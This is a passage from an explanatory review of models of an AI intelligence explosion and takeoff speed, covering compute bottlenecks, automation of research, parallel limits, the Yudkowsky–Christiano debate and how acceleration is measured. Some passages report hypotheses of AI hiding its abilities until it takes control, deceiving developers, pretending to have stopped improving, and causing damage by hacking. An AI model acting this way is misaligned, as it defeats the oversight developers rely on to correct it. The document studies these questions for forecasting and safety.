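| 1,000,000 | 1 | 2.0 | 1,000 | 320,000 |

At ε = 0.5, a million times as many researchers achieve only twice as much. Effective research has a maximum like this whenever ε is below 1, so progress can keep accelerating only if β is negative, meaning that each discovery makes the next one easier. Whitfill and Wu (2025) derive this condition in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* and find it implausible, because a constant number of human researchers could then produce an explosion too. If ε is above 1, the threshold is still r > 1. If ε is exactly 1,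 r times labour's share of research costs must be above 1. In that case, if computing makes up two thirds of those costs, as Ho and Whitfill estimated for OpenAI, r must be above 3, which is near the top of their range for language models.

To estimate ε, Whitfill and Wu collected 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Over that time, computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee. Taken at face value, this response gives an ε of 2.58, which would mean labour can replace chips fairly easily.

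Their second estimate assumes that an experiment is informative only if it is nearly as large as the company's biggest training run. If a company's stock of research chips and its biggest run both grow tenfold, it can't run any more of these experiments than before. Measured this way, experiments have become more expensive relative to wages, and the estimate of ε is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value in the table's column where extra labour achieves nothing.

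So the same 27 observations support opposite conclusions, depending on whether experiments must grow with the largest models. If they must, more efficient software doesn't solve the problem by itself. Each experiment takes less compute, but the company can also train a more powerful model, which the next experiment has to match.

We can't tell from the data which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed, based on a news report about OpenAI's 2024 spending, that every company used a third as much computing power for research as for training. That assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments the same every year, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The first estimate relies on better data, but adding the size of training runs to the calculation changed the answer completely, which shouldn't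 have happened if its model were correct.

Researchers may also learn to get more from small experiments. If they can extrapolate reliably from runs a thousandth the size of the largest, they can do a thousand times as many with the same chips. A fixed advantage like this wouldn't change the threshold, but AI that kept getting better at extrapolating would keep raising the number of useful experiments a fixed stock of chips could run. Chan and colleagues point out that some extrapolation from very small models already works, though nobody knows how far it can go. Companies will probably keep buying chips too, which is why *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, calls models that assume a fixed stock conservative in that respect.

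Data could also run short. According to Chan and colleagues, the supply of internet text will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the present rate of progress. Recent progress in mathematics and programming has relied instead on reinforcement learning with automatic checks, a method that also suits AI research.

### The tasks that remain

Suppose a research project takes ten days, and AI can do nine days' worth of the work. Even if AI does its part instantly, the project still takes a day, so research becomes at most ten times as fast. Economists call the remaining work a weak link or a bottleneck.

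A project is less constrained if researchers can make up for a shortage of one kind of work with more of another, for example by analysing old results more thoroughly when new ones are slow to arrive. Let α be the share of tasks AI can do, and let ε now measure how well one task can replace another. If AI were infinitely good at its tasks and people moved to the rest, research would speed up by a factor of

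(1/(1 − α))^(1/(1 − ε)).

| Share of tasks AI can do | ε = 0 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 | 370 |
| 99% | 100 | 10,000 | 130,000 |

As long as ε is below 1, the speed-up has a limit if humans still do a fixed share of the tasks. But the limit rises steeply as that share shrinks, so the pace of automation matters more than whether humans still do some tasks.

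Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, shows how research approaches such a limit. If AI becomes 1% better at the tasks it already does, research speeds up by 1% times AI's share of the research budget, so a 20% share gives a gain of 0.2%. As AI improves further, a sensible lab shifts spending towards the tasks that are slowing research, so AI's share falls and the next improvement helps less. Making AI better at the same tasks therefore has diminishing returns, but extending it to new tasks raises the limit.

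In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) apply the same reasoning to the whole economy. Software accounts for about 2% of American output. If AI did everything software does now, infinitely well, output would rise by only about 2% at ε = 0.5. At their preferred value of 0.3, infinite productivity in a third of the economy, roughly the share spent on office work, would raise output by less than a fifth. These figures are low partly because the calculation keeps everyone else in their present job.

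They also simulated an economy in which automation produces ideas and ideas speed up automation. If machines keep improving relative to people at the rate seen in American business since 1950, annual growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, annual growth approaches 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks must always be done by people.

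In the slower simulation, Jones and Tonetti compared a future in which machines eventually do every task with one in which 3% of tasks always need a person. The two futures are indistinguishable for about 75 years. Growth later explodes if machines do everything, but eventually falls to a low rate if some tasks still need people. A permanent bottleneck may therefore have no visible effect until the economy is close to it.

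The result depends heavily on the pace of automation. Jones and Tonetti measured the past pace by asking ChatGPT's research tool which tasks machines had taken over and when, a step they call heroic. If the true pace was half what they measured, their minimum estimate of how fast machines gained on people in American business falls from 3.6 to 0.1 percentage points a year. The future pace is even more uncertain. Bayesian Investor, in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), accepts much of the argument but expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, predicting that automation will come earlier than Jones and Tonetti assume. Coey, in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), traces the disagreement mainly to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks.

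AI research probably has fewer bottlenecks than the economy as a whole, because most of it happens on computers, while much of the economy consists of work like nursing or rewiring old houses. National income could therefore grow slowly even while the loop runs fast inside AI companies. Bottlenecks also offer little protection against harm. Charles Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that breaking one link is enough to break a chain, so AI that excels only at software could do great damage by hacking long before it made everyone rich.

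### Cheaper AI and more capable AI

The estimates of r in the previous section assume that AI already does all the research. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, examines what happens while people still do part of it. Software progress then raises both efficiency, the amount of work AI gets out of each chip on tasks it can do, and capability, the share of tasks it can do.

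A sustained explosion needs both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough, and the slower one determines the acceleration. If capability lags, research runs into the limit in the table above. If efficiency lags, the same chips have to cover more and more tasks. AI can then take over almost the whole research process, but its workforce isn't growing, and ideas keep getting harder to find.

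To state the condition, suppose that doubling software quality multiplies efficiency by 2^η and divides the share of tasks that need people by 2^μ. Growth keeps accelerating if

λη/β > 1 and λμ/((1 − ε)β) > 1.

These are two versions of r, one for efficiency and one for capability. The capability version contains 1 − ε because a shrinking human share helps more when tasks can partly replace each other. AI never takes over the last task in this model, but the explosion can still happen if the human share shrinks fast enough.

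Tadepalli estimated both returns from recent growth rates. AI's efficiency at a fixed level of performance has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, and research staff about 2.4-fold. Dividing the continuous growth rate of efficiency (0.92) by that of research staff (0.86) gives efficiency returns of 1.07.

Capability is harder to measure, because nobody has a full list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli used METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to software. The spread of lengths among METR's 96 tasks suggests that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that still needs people. With ε at 0.61, the capability returns are 3.45. But METR chose those tasks to test models, and the work inside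 an AI company may include many more long projects.

To see how much the errors matter, Tadepalli drew each input at random from a plausible range and repeated the calculation 200,000 times.

| Result | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both returns above 1, so an explosion | 49% |
| Only capability returns above 1 | 37% |
| Only efficiency returns above 1 | 7% |
| Neither above 1 | 7% |

The 95% interval for returns is 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and 0.60 to 8.22 for capability. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% figure as the probability of an explosion, since it depends on ranges chosen to cover the published evidence. The finding that efficiency has lower returns than capability is more robust, and it held in 80% of simulations. At the central estimates, cutting efficiency returns by about 6% would be enough to prevent an explosion in the model.

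Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. No explosion occurred in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, while one occurred in 85% of the fastest fifth.

Published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten or more. The lowest comes from researchers who retrained older kinds of language model with and without particular innovations. They could account for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but a factor of 2,700 came from changes whose benefit grows with the amount of computing. The remaining factor of 2.6 over eleven years is about 9% a year. If only that part continued with a fixed stock of chips, the efficiency returns would be about 0.1, far below the threshold. Tadepalli gives this estimate some weight, alongside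 three much higher ones.

In Tadepalli's model, experiments use no chips, so the bottleneck that Whitfill and Wu studied would slow progress further than these results show. The model also treats AI with better judgement than any human researcher only as more efficient AI. But if choosing the right experiment matters as much as many AI researchers think, a few such systems could achieve more than the model allows.

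### How many researchers can work at once?

Even with plenty of chips and every research task automated, some research steps have to happen one after another. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) illustrates this with a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers would double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they need to find improvements, install them, test them, and use the results to look for more.

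Trammell therefore adds a limit on how much research effort people or AI can usefully apply at one time. Better technology raises this limit. For example, an accurate simulator would let engineers test many changes to the factory at once, and software that coordinates AI agents lets a project use more of them. Research then depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the means of dividing up their work.

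In the previous section's example, with λ at 0.8 and β at 0.5, the growth rate rose by 23% each time software quality doubled. This assumed that the whole doubled workforce could find useful work. If the number of workers with useful work rises by only 74% per doubling, the growth rate rises by 10%. At 54%, the growth rate stays constant, so growth is exponential, and below that the growth rate falls. The change could come without warning, because a limit on useful work has no effect until the workforce reaches it.

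Historical estimates of r are still useful, but mainly for ruling out an explosion. If software quality has grown more slowly than research effort, full automation won't produce an explosion in Trammell's model either. If software quality has grown faster, the outcome depends on how quickly the limit rises, which hardly anyone has tried to measure.

The limit has two main causes. One is that the generation time can't be shorter than the time the experiments take. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that a growing AI workforce would do the easily divided work first, leaving little except waiting for experiments that must be run in sequence. The other is that copies of the same model duplicate each other's work. Trammell remarks that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

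AIs that do research should be easier to coordinate than human researchers in some ways. A new copy doesn't need years of training, and it can read every colleague's code and results. Developers may also learn to make copies that think differently from one another. Trammell expects the switch from people to AI to greatly raise the limit, perhaps all at once, and still thinks automation will probably cause a technological explosion.

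To measure the limit, he proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as speeding up NanoGPT training, and the same amount of time. The fixed time is important because the agents' progress in the earlier NanoGPT experiment levelled off as they spent more, and either duplicated work or a lack of remaining easy improvements could have caused that.

### A ceiling changes how far growth goes

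No amount of research can make software infinitely efficient. Chan and colleagues note that r must eventually fall below 1 as progress nears physical and computational limits. The simplest way to add a ceiling K to self-reinforcing growth is the factor that bends exponential growth into a logistic curve:

dA/dt = kA^p(1 − A/K).

The percentage growth rate rises until A reaches K(p − 1)/p and then falls to zero. The table uses Chan and colleagues' central figures of p = 1.39 and a first doubling that would take 4.5 months without a ceiling.

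| Ceiling, compared with today's software | Peak growth rate, compared with the start | Months to reach half the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.2 times | 12 |
| 100 times | 2.7 times | 16 |
| 1,000 times | 6.5 times | 18 |
| 1,000,000 times | 96 times | 19 |

A low ceiling makes the acceleration barely noticeable, but raising the ceiling from a thousand to a million delays the halfway point by only a month. A microphone's squeal also stops growing at the amplifier's maximum, but by then it is uncomfortably loud for anyone near the loudspeaker.

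For the growth rate to reach ten times its starting value in this model, the ceiling must be about 3,000 times today's level. The gain between 2012 and 2023 was larger, at 6,930-fold, but that doesn't mean another such gain is available, particularly with a fixed stock of chips. Mathematicians have proved that some problems, such as sorting a list by comparing its items, require a minimum number of steps. Nobody has a useful bound of this kind for training a capable AI, so the room left for software progress is unknown.

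How far a takeoff can go depends on how far the ceiling is above human ability. If the best possible software on existing chips is only slightly better than a human expert, growth will stop before AI gets far ahead, but if it is a thousand times better, AI can pass people and keep accelerating for some time before the ceiling has any effect.

### Thorstad's case against the singularity

The philosopher David Thorstad (2024) brings several of these limits together in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. The hypothesis is that self-improving AI will grow in intelligence at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. Thorstad grants that AI may come close to human intelligence, but he argues that the growth supposed to follow is so unusual that its defenders should provide very strong evidence for it.

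Much of the criticism concerns the philosophical arguments for such growth. Chalmers argues that more intelligent designers build proportionally more intelligent machines, and supports this by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. Turing was somewhat better at design, and the result was the computer. Thorstad replies that a single case from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, can't show what happens after many rounds of improvement. The reply is convincing, since a singularity depends on whether the proportional relationship holds at every level of intelligence.

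Thorstad also argues that ideas get harder to find, whoever is looking for them. Sustaining Moore's law (the doubling of transistors on a chip every two years) took 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. Even a slight increase in difficulty, compounded over many rounds, would greatly slow growth.

But the research workforce also compounds, so progress can accelerate even as ideas get harder to find, as long as r is above 1. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) suggests that automated research could outweigh the growing difficulty, because adding chips is much quicker than educating scientists. The paper leaves open whether AI can go beyond existing concepts or will only work through them faster than people do.

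Another objection is that exponential growth in computing has produced only linear gains in performance, for example in chess ratings, weather forecasts and protein folding. Chess supports this less than it seems to, because the standard rating scale is logarithmic. Every 400 points multiply a player's odds against a given opponent by ten, so a steady rise in rating means exponential growth in those odds. Results like these depend on the unit of measurement, and intelligence has no agreed unit. The economic version of the argument avoids this problem by counting how much research a given stock of chips can do, though it assumes that enough ordinary researchers can replace a brilliant one.

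Thorstad's demand for strong evidence is harder to answer. If world output has grown hyperbolically for most of history, further acceleration may not seem extraordinary, but that history is uncertain and doesn't show that intelligence would grow in the same way. The estimates of r are better evidence than the example of Turing, but they describe only existing software, and the hypothesis concerns software many orders of magnitude better. They can therefore support the first few doublings of an explosion much more strongly than the last. Those early doublings may be enough to matter, because in Chan and colleagues' calculation the pace of progress rises tenfold within nine doublings.

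## How suddenly research would pass from people to AI

The tests for an intelligence explosion mostly apply to AI that already does all of its own research. How much warning people get depends on what happens in the years before that. AI might take over a little more of the work each year, so that research speeds up visibly for a long time. Or it might contribute little until a new model can do nearly everything, and millions of AI researchers join a few thousand human ones within months.

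### Why the last tenth could go fastest

If AI does a share a of research work instantly and at no cost, and people do the rest, research runs 1/(1 − a) times as fast as before. This is the simplest case of the previous section's formula for unautomated tasks. Suppose a rises from zero by 10 percentage points a year, reaching 100% after ten years. Research takes five years to double in speed, but later it speeds up from 10 to 100 times its original rate in less than eleven months.

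After t years, the speed is 10/(10 − t). A growth exponent of 2 and a starting rate of 10% produce the same hyperbola, but this example contains no feedback. Automation advances by 10 percentage points a year however fast research runs, and the curve steepens only because the human share of the work shrinks towards zero. So a research speed that seems to be heading for infinity doesn't prove that a feedback loop is running.

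Automating more tasks is itself a research problem, though, so faster research should speed up automation. If the two speeds are proportional, then

da/dt = 0.1/(1 − a), which gives (1 − a)² = 1 − t/5.

Automation now finishes in five years. The first tenth of the work takes about eleven months to automate, and each further tenth takes about five weeks less than the one before, so the last takes 18 days. The first half takes three years and nine months in total, and the second half takes only fifteen months. Someone who extrapolated from the average pace of the first half would expect the second to take just as long.

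### Less convenient assumptions

AI labour takes time and uses chips, and experiments take time whoever runs them. If AI does its share of research ten times as fast as people would, research can never run more than ten times as fast as before. The transition then takes five and a half years, and the last tenth takes 53 days.

The formula also assumes that people move to whatever work remains. A lab might have half its staff writing code and half designing experiments, with both groups fully busy. If AI takes over the coding but the coders can't design experiments, the lab completes no more research than before. At the other extreme, researchers might partly replace the remaining tasks with ones AI does well. With an elasticity of 0.5, as in the previous section, the speed-up is squared, the whole transition takes three years and four months, and the last tenth takes about a day.

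Such short times can't be literally right if further automation requires new models. In the five-year example, AI goes from 78% of the work to all of it in the last three months, which is about as long as it takes to train a leading model. AI would probably take over the remaining 22% later than the formula predicts, in one or two jumps.

The order in which tasks are automated matters even more, because the last tasks may be the hardest. The table uses the same assumptions about feedback and free, instant AI labour, but changes how much research it takes to automate each further percentage point.

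| Research needed for each further point | Years to 50% | Years to 90% | From 90% to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same | 3.75 | 4.95 | 18 days |
| Doubles when the human share halves | 5 | 9 | 1 year |
| Quadruples when the human share halves | 6.9 | 23 | never finishes |

In the middle row, the growing difficulty exactly cancels the faster research, so automation advances by a steady 10 points a year. In the bottom row, people always have something left to do, and research speed grows exponentially at 10% a year. The same loop can therefore produce a sudden handover or none at all, depending on the difficulty of the tasks AI can't yet do, which nobody can measure well.

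### Equations with a switch

Early models of an intelligence explosion usually left out the handover. In *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), Yudkowsky turned the example of researchers who run on the computers they improve into an equation. If y is time as the researchers experience it, and chip speed in suitable units is e^y, then

dy/dt = e^y, which gives a chip speed of 1/(C − t).

C is the date at which the speed becomes infinite. Moravec (1999) had set up almost the same model in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, with the world's stock of knowledge in place of the researchers' time. Even a long setback barely delays such a process. If research stalls for ten years of the researchers' time while they run at 64 times human speed, about eight weeks pass in the outside world.

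Yudkowsky also proposed testing whether a loop is strong by changing its output and seeing how much the rate of progress responds. If the researchers run on the chips, chips six doublings ahead make progress 64 times as fast. But Yudkowsky guessed that giving Intel's human engineers computers from ten years in the future, or ten years in the past, would change the doubling time of about eighteen months by only a month or so. A former Intel engineer disagreed in the comments, estimating that the time to design a chip scales closely with computing power, although physical experiments on manufacturing would speed up much less. If so, a substantial part of the loop was already running while people did the research, which makes a clean switch from off to on less realistic.

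The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a more general equation in the book *Superintelligence* (2014):

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power/recalcitrance.

Optimization power is the effort put into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. Once AI works on itself, the effort is roughly c + I, where c is the outside world's contribution and I is the system's own intelligence. The shape of growth then depends on recalcitrance. If recalcitrance is constant, growth is exponential. If it falls in proportion to 1/I, growth is hyperbolic, with a rate that approaches proportionality to I². Benthall (2017) pointed out in *Don't Fear the Reaper* that if recalcitrance rises in proportion to I, growth becomes linear and there is no explosion.

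Thorstad's figures for Moore's law show that the human effort behind it has grown greatly. This weakens the case for falling recalcitrance, which assumes that computing has improved exponentially under roughly constant effort. Benthall also argued that a system can't keep improving its predictions by rewriting its software alone, because it eventually needs faster hardware and better data. How much a system could improve before reaching that limit is still unknown.

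Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it lasted decades or centuries, moderate if it lasted months or years, and fast if it lasted minutes to days. One argument for a fast takeoff is that a new human-level AI could immediately read the whole internet or move to much more hardware. In *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's discussion of Bostrom's chapter, a participant objected that developers would have used these resources already, before reaching human level. Another replied that weaker systems might be unable to use them, but conceded that the sudden gain in ability would then need an explanation. Language models support the objection, since they were trained on much of the internet long before they could do research.

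### Replacing the switch with a dial

Sammy Martin (2020), in *Modelling Continuous Progress*, combined these equations and let self-improvement begin at any degree of sharpness:

dI/dt = cI + s × f(I) × I², where f(I) = 1/(1 + e^(−d(I − I_AGI))).

The first term is ordinary progress, and the second is the contribution of self-improving AI. The function f is an S-curve that rises from near 0 to near 1 as intelligence passes the level of AGI, and d sets its steepness. If d is infinite, self-improvement switches on all at once. A separate parameter, s, sets how powerful self-improvement is once it is running.

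As an illustration, Martin scaled the model so that I doubles every 23 years under ordinary progress, about as fast as the world economy grows. The table uses s = 5 and places AGI at four times the starting level. Its top and bottom rows match the doubling times Martin reports for a gradual and a sudden start.

| Sharpness (d) | First doubling (years) | Second doubling | Third doubling | Years until AGI |
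|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9 | 4 | 1.2 | 13 |
| 1 | 15 | 6 | 1.1 | 21 |
| 2 | 22 | 10 | 0.9 | 32 |
| Infinite | 23 | 23 | 0.8 | 46 |

The third doubling takes about a year in every row, so a gradual start hardly changes how fast growth eventually becomes. But it does give people more warning. In the top row, they see doubling times fall from 9 years to 4 before they fall to 1, while in the bottom row nothing unusual happens for 46 years. A gradual start also brings AGI much sooner, because weaker AI has already been helping with research.

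Part of that head start comes from the starting assumptions. In the top row, AI already makes progress almost twice as fast on the first day, while in the bottom row it contributes nothing. If we slow ordinary progress until both cases begin at the same growth rate, the gradual case reaches AGI after about 19 years instead of 13. It still gets there far ahead of the sudden case, but only because both cases place AGI at the same level of intelligence. Yudkowsky objects to this kind of comparison because people who expect a sudden takeoff may also expect it to need less progress from here.

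An abrupt start can have a modest effect if s is small. With d infinite and s at 0.1, the third doubling takes 15 years instead of 23, a sudden change that many people might not notice. The eventual singularity also depends on the I² in the self-improvement term. If that term grew only in proportion to I, the dial would control a move from one exponential to a faster one.

### How long might the handover take?

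Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?*, similarly distinguish how long the transition takes from how much it speeds up progress. They think the transition could take months to decades and make progress 2 to 100 times as fast. For example, progress could become 20 times as fast over ten years, or twice as fast over three months.

Davidson and colleagues date the transition by how much extra labour would speed up progress. Suppose 1% more human researchers would make progress 0.5% faster. The transition begins when 1% more AI would make it 0.05% faster, a tenth as much, and ends when 1% more AI would make it 0.45% faster, nine tenths as much. By this definition, the transition can end while people still do essential work, since 1% more people would still help at least as much as 1% more AI. They acknowledge that the cut-offs are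 arbitrary.

They expect the transition to be most sudden in software. Software tasks are entirely virtual and less varied than those in chip design or manufacturing. Examples of the work are plentiful online, and the experts who could supply more already work at the AI companies. Chip design is also virtual but has less public data, while building factories requires physical work, where collecting data is slow. Software also has the shortest delays. If the software transition comes first and makes AI much more capable, the others could then begin very suddenly.

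The initial speed-up could also be largest for software, because the number of researchers can jump without waiting for new chips or factories. Davidson and colleagues cite estimates of a 2- to 20-fold speed-up, which they call very speculative. For chips, they cite interviews with experts, who thought an AI designer working 100 times as fast as people might make hardware progress 2 to 4 times as fast over the following year.

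### Davidson's 2023 model

In an earlier model by Davidson, the central forecast was that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. AI would be far beyond human ability 1 to 12 months later. In Bostrom's terms, this is a moderate takeoff.

According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, Davidson's model ranks AIs by the computing needed to train them, adjusted for improvements in software. The largest models of 2022 used about 10²⁴ operations, and a human-level AI might need around 10³⁵. Davidson thought an AI able to do 100% of jobs would most likely need about 10,000 times as much computing as one able to do 20%, but the factor could be anything from 10 to a billion. Investment, better chips and better software help to close this gap, and AI increasingly contributes to the research behind chips and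 software.

An example shows why the model's last stage goes so fast. Suppose 20,000 people double the efficiency of AI software every two years, so each doubling takes 40,000 person-years of work. By the time AGI arrives, the easy ideas are gone and a doubling takes 4 million person-years. But the chips that trained the AGI can run 100 million copies of it on a tenth of their capacity. If the copies could divide the work perfectly, they would finish a doubling in about two weeks.

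The model includes only mild bottlenecks. Davidson's setting corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of about 0.67, which, in the previous section's formula, lets research run up to 1,000 times as fast once AI can do 90% of the tasks. Astral Codex Ten found that changing most settings shifted the dates but still produced some kind of explosion. The exceptions included very severe bottlenecks and a very low benefit from having more workers at once, the two limits that later researchers have studied most closely.

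Some of the model dated quickly. It assumed investors would "wake up" to AI around 2034, which Astral Codex Ten already considered much too late a few months after the report came out. Davidson's later work treats software separately. His estimates with Eth leave out growth in the stock of chips, and in his simulation with Halperin and others, software research is automated far ahead of other work. This work gives less reason than the three-year forecast to expect research and the wider economy to pass to AI on the same schedule.

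### Would weaker AI give a warning?

Davidson's model assumes that AI improves along a continuous path. Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, have long disputed whether it will. In a 2018 essay, Christiano predicted that world output would double within some four-year period before it first doubled within one year. Output now grows about 3% a year and takes about 25 years to double, so growth would pass through roughly 19% a year before reaching 100%. Christiano sees AI as a further, faster step in the hyperbolic growth of the past. He expects AI that helps research a little to come first, then AI that helps a good deal, then AI that transforms it. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he still gave a faster takeoff a chance of about one in three.

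In a 2021 exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky accepted that there would be precursors but denied that they would have much effect. An hour before the first nuclear reactor started, it almost worked but produced no useful power. A year before Bitcoin launched, no currency had 95% of Bitcoin's ideas and a tenth of its transactions. Similarly, an AI built with nineteen of the twenty necessary insights might have far less than 95% of the final system's abilities.

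The historical record partly supports both sides. AI Impacts found that large jumps are rare in technologies that are already improving. But it excludes cases where a measure first rises above zero, because its method would count these as infinitely many years of progress in one step. Several of Yudkowsky's examples are such cases, including the first aeroplane that could fly. AI already does some research, so it looks more like an improving technology, unless it still completely lacks an essential ability.

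Even useful precursors might not show up in economic statistics. Yudkowsky expects regulators to delay products such as self-driving cars for years, and thinks an AI with hostile aims might hide its abilities until it no longer needed to. On this view, world output could stay on trend until AI suddenly took control. Christiano replied that smooth trends should also appear elsewhere, such as in benchmark scores or what people pay for AI, and invited Yudkowsky to name a better measure.

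Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagree about what human evolution implies for AI. Human brains are only three or four times as large as those of chimpanzees, yet only humans build spacecraft. Yudkowsky concludes that a modest change in design can unlock many abilities at once. Christiano answers that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for skill at technology, so an easy improvement could go unused for a long time, whereas AI companies deliberately look for useful abilities. This weakens the analogy but doesn't refute it, because companies can only select for abilities they know how to test and train.

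### Does crossing 1 make a jump?

Yudkowsky's argument from feedback uses the example of two almost identical nuclear reactions, where one with a reproduction factor of 0.999 dies out and one with 1.001 runs away. He and Nate Soares use the same example in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, written to accompany their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that threshold effects often come from feedback loops, and that AI building smarter AI might be one such case. AI could also cross a threshold by gaining an ability it lacks, such as good long-term memory.

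But as in Burtsev's model, a loop only just above the threshold grows very slowly. If each trip around the loop takes three months, a gain of 1.001 per trip would take more than 170 years to double a lead. A sudden takeoff requires the gain to climb quickly or the trips to be very short, and Yudkowsky expects AI to pass from mediocre to excellent self-improvement within a month or less. Astral Codex Ten finds Christiano's picture more natural, because AI that helps programmers is already part of the loop and each better version helps a little more. A large gap between these systems and a runaway one is possible, but that claim needs separate evidence.

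Yudkowsky and Soares think a fast takeoff is fairly likely, but their main argument, that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, doesn't depend on it. They argue for acting early because nobody knows where a threshold lies.

### Continuous in which respect?

In *Continuity Assumptions* (2022), Jan Kulveit argues that much of AI safety is divided in the same way. The generality of AI's reasoning, its power, and its ability to deceive people could each grow continuously or in jumps. In principle, one could grow smoothly while another jumps, but people who expect a jump in one tend to expect jumps in the rest.

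Kulveit thinks the main benefit of continuity is that systems "in between" exist. If skill at deception grows continuously, developers should encounter AI that tries to deceive them but does it badly. They could study this system, test their safety methods on it and slow down before training a more capable one. A commenter objected that this is little help if an AI goes from a small child's level to superintelligence in 24 hours. Kulveit answered that developers who monitor training could still stop it partway. That is true only if their tests work faster than the AI improves. Another commenter added that the AI might pretend to have stopped improving.

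These views make different predictions, some of which people could check before a takeoff is over.

| View | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | World output doubles in four years before it doubles in one | AI transforms the world while output is still growing at its usual rate |
| Yudkowsky | Precursors have little effect, and output stays near its trend until a sudden break | AI doubles world output over four years without a break |
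| Kulveit | Intermediate systems appear in each important respect, such as AI that deceives badly | AI goes from no sign of deception to skilled deception in one step |
| Davidson and colleagues | Software research probably passes to AI first and most suddenly | Chip design or production passes to AI before software does |

Before any abrupt change, Yudkowsky's forecast is hard to distinguish from ordinary steady growth, so a quiet economy does little to confirm it. Christiano's forecast requires output to complete a four-year doubling, as well as to grow continuously. The three-year transition in Davidson's 2023 forecast could be smooth throughout and still be too short to include that doubling.

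## Measuring acceleration in AI: scales, company data and early detection

Whether AI progress is speeding up can depend on the unit of measurement. When a chess program's rating rises at a constant rate, its odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially, and nothing about chess makes either scale preferable.

The two scales do agree about singularities. If the odds became infinite on some date, the rating would too, because the logarithm of a quantity grows without limit whenever the quantity does. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* concludes that the choice of scale matters much less for detecting a singularity than for detecting acceleration. But this agreement fails if one scale has a maximum and the other doesn't.

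Suppose an AI model makes mistakes that ruin a task at a steady average rate, and its developers reduce that rate by the same amount every year.

| Year | Fatal mistakes per 10 hours of work | One-hour tasks completed | Length of task completed half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 37% | 42 minutes |
| 1 | 8 | 45% | 52 minutes |
| 2 | 6 | 55% | 69 minutes |
| 3 | 4 | 67% | 1.7 hours |
| 4 | 2 | 82% | 3.5 hours |
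| 5 | 0 | 100% | infinite |

The values in the last column follow a hyperbola with a growth exponent of 2 and a singularity in year five, even though the number of mistakes falls linearly and the example contains no feedback loop. The singularity occurs because the model stops making mistakes on tasks of this kind in year five. Physicists use the term "coordinate singularity" for an infinity that comes only from the method of measurement.

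METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts, resembles the last column. A model with an infinite horizon would be perfectly reliable at the routine computer work in METR's benchmark. It might still be unable to learn from experience or come up with original ideas, which the benchmark doesn't test. The horizon also measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, not how fast it works, so a rising horizon doesn't by itself mean that each cycle of the research loop is getting shorter.

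### Emergent abilities

A dispute about measurement scales began in 2022, when Jason Wei and colleagues collected examples of what they called emergent abilities, which were absent in small language models and present in large ones. On some arithmetic problems, models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training compute, and then scores rose sharply. Researchers could not have predicted from the smaller models' results when this would happen.

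Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from the scoring. Suppose a model earns a point on a sum with a five-digit answer only if every digit is right. If it gets each digit right half the time, it will score 3%. At 70% per digit it will score 17%, at 90%, 59%, and at 99%, 95%. The skill improves gradually, but the score stays low and then rises sharply. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the jumps in arithmetic largely disappeared. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on one large set of tests appeared under just two scoring rules, neither of which gave partial credit.

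This explains many of the jumps, but not all. The error of the two-layer network described earlier is a continuous measure, yet it has a long plateau and then drops suddenly. Small transformers have similar plateaus. A smooth score is also easier to find after a jump than before it, because a forecaster has to know in advance which partial skill to track. And partial credit may be the wrong way to measure the consequences. A program with one wrong line may be useless to a researcher, so an all-or-nothing score can be a good guide to when AI begins to help.

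### Have the doubling times shortened?

METR's time horizon has been growing roughly twice as fast since 2024 as it did before. It used to double about every seven months. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, puts the recent doubling time at about four months, while Chan and colleagues put it at about three since 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the benchmark's 2026 update, reports that growth has risen from about threefold to tenfold a year, which shortens the doubling time from 7.6 months to 3.6.

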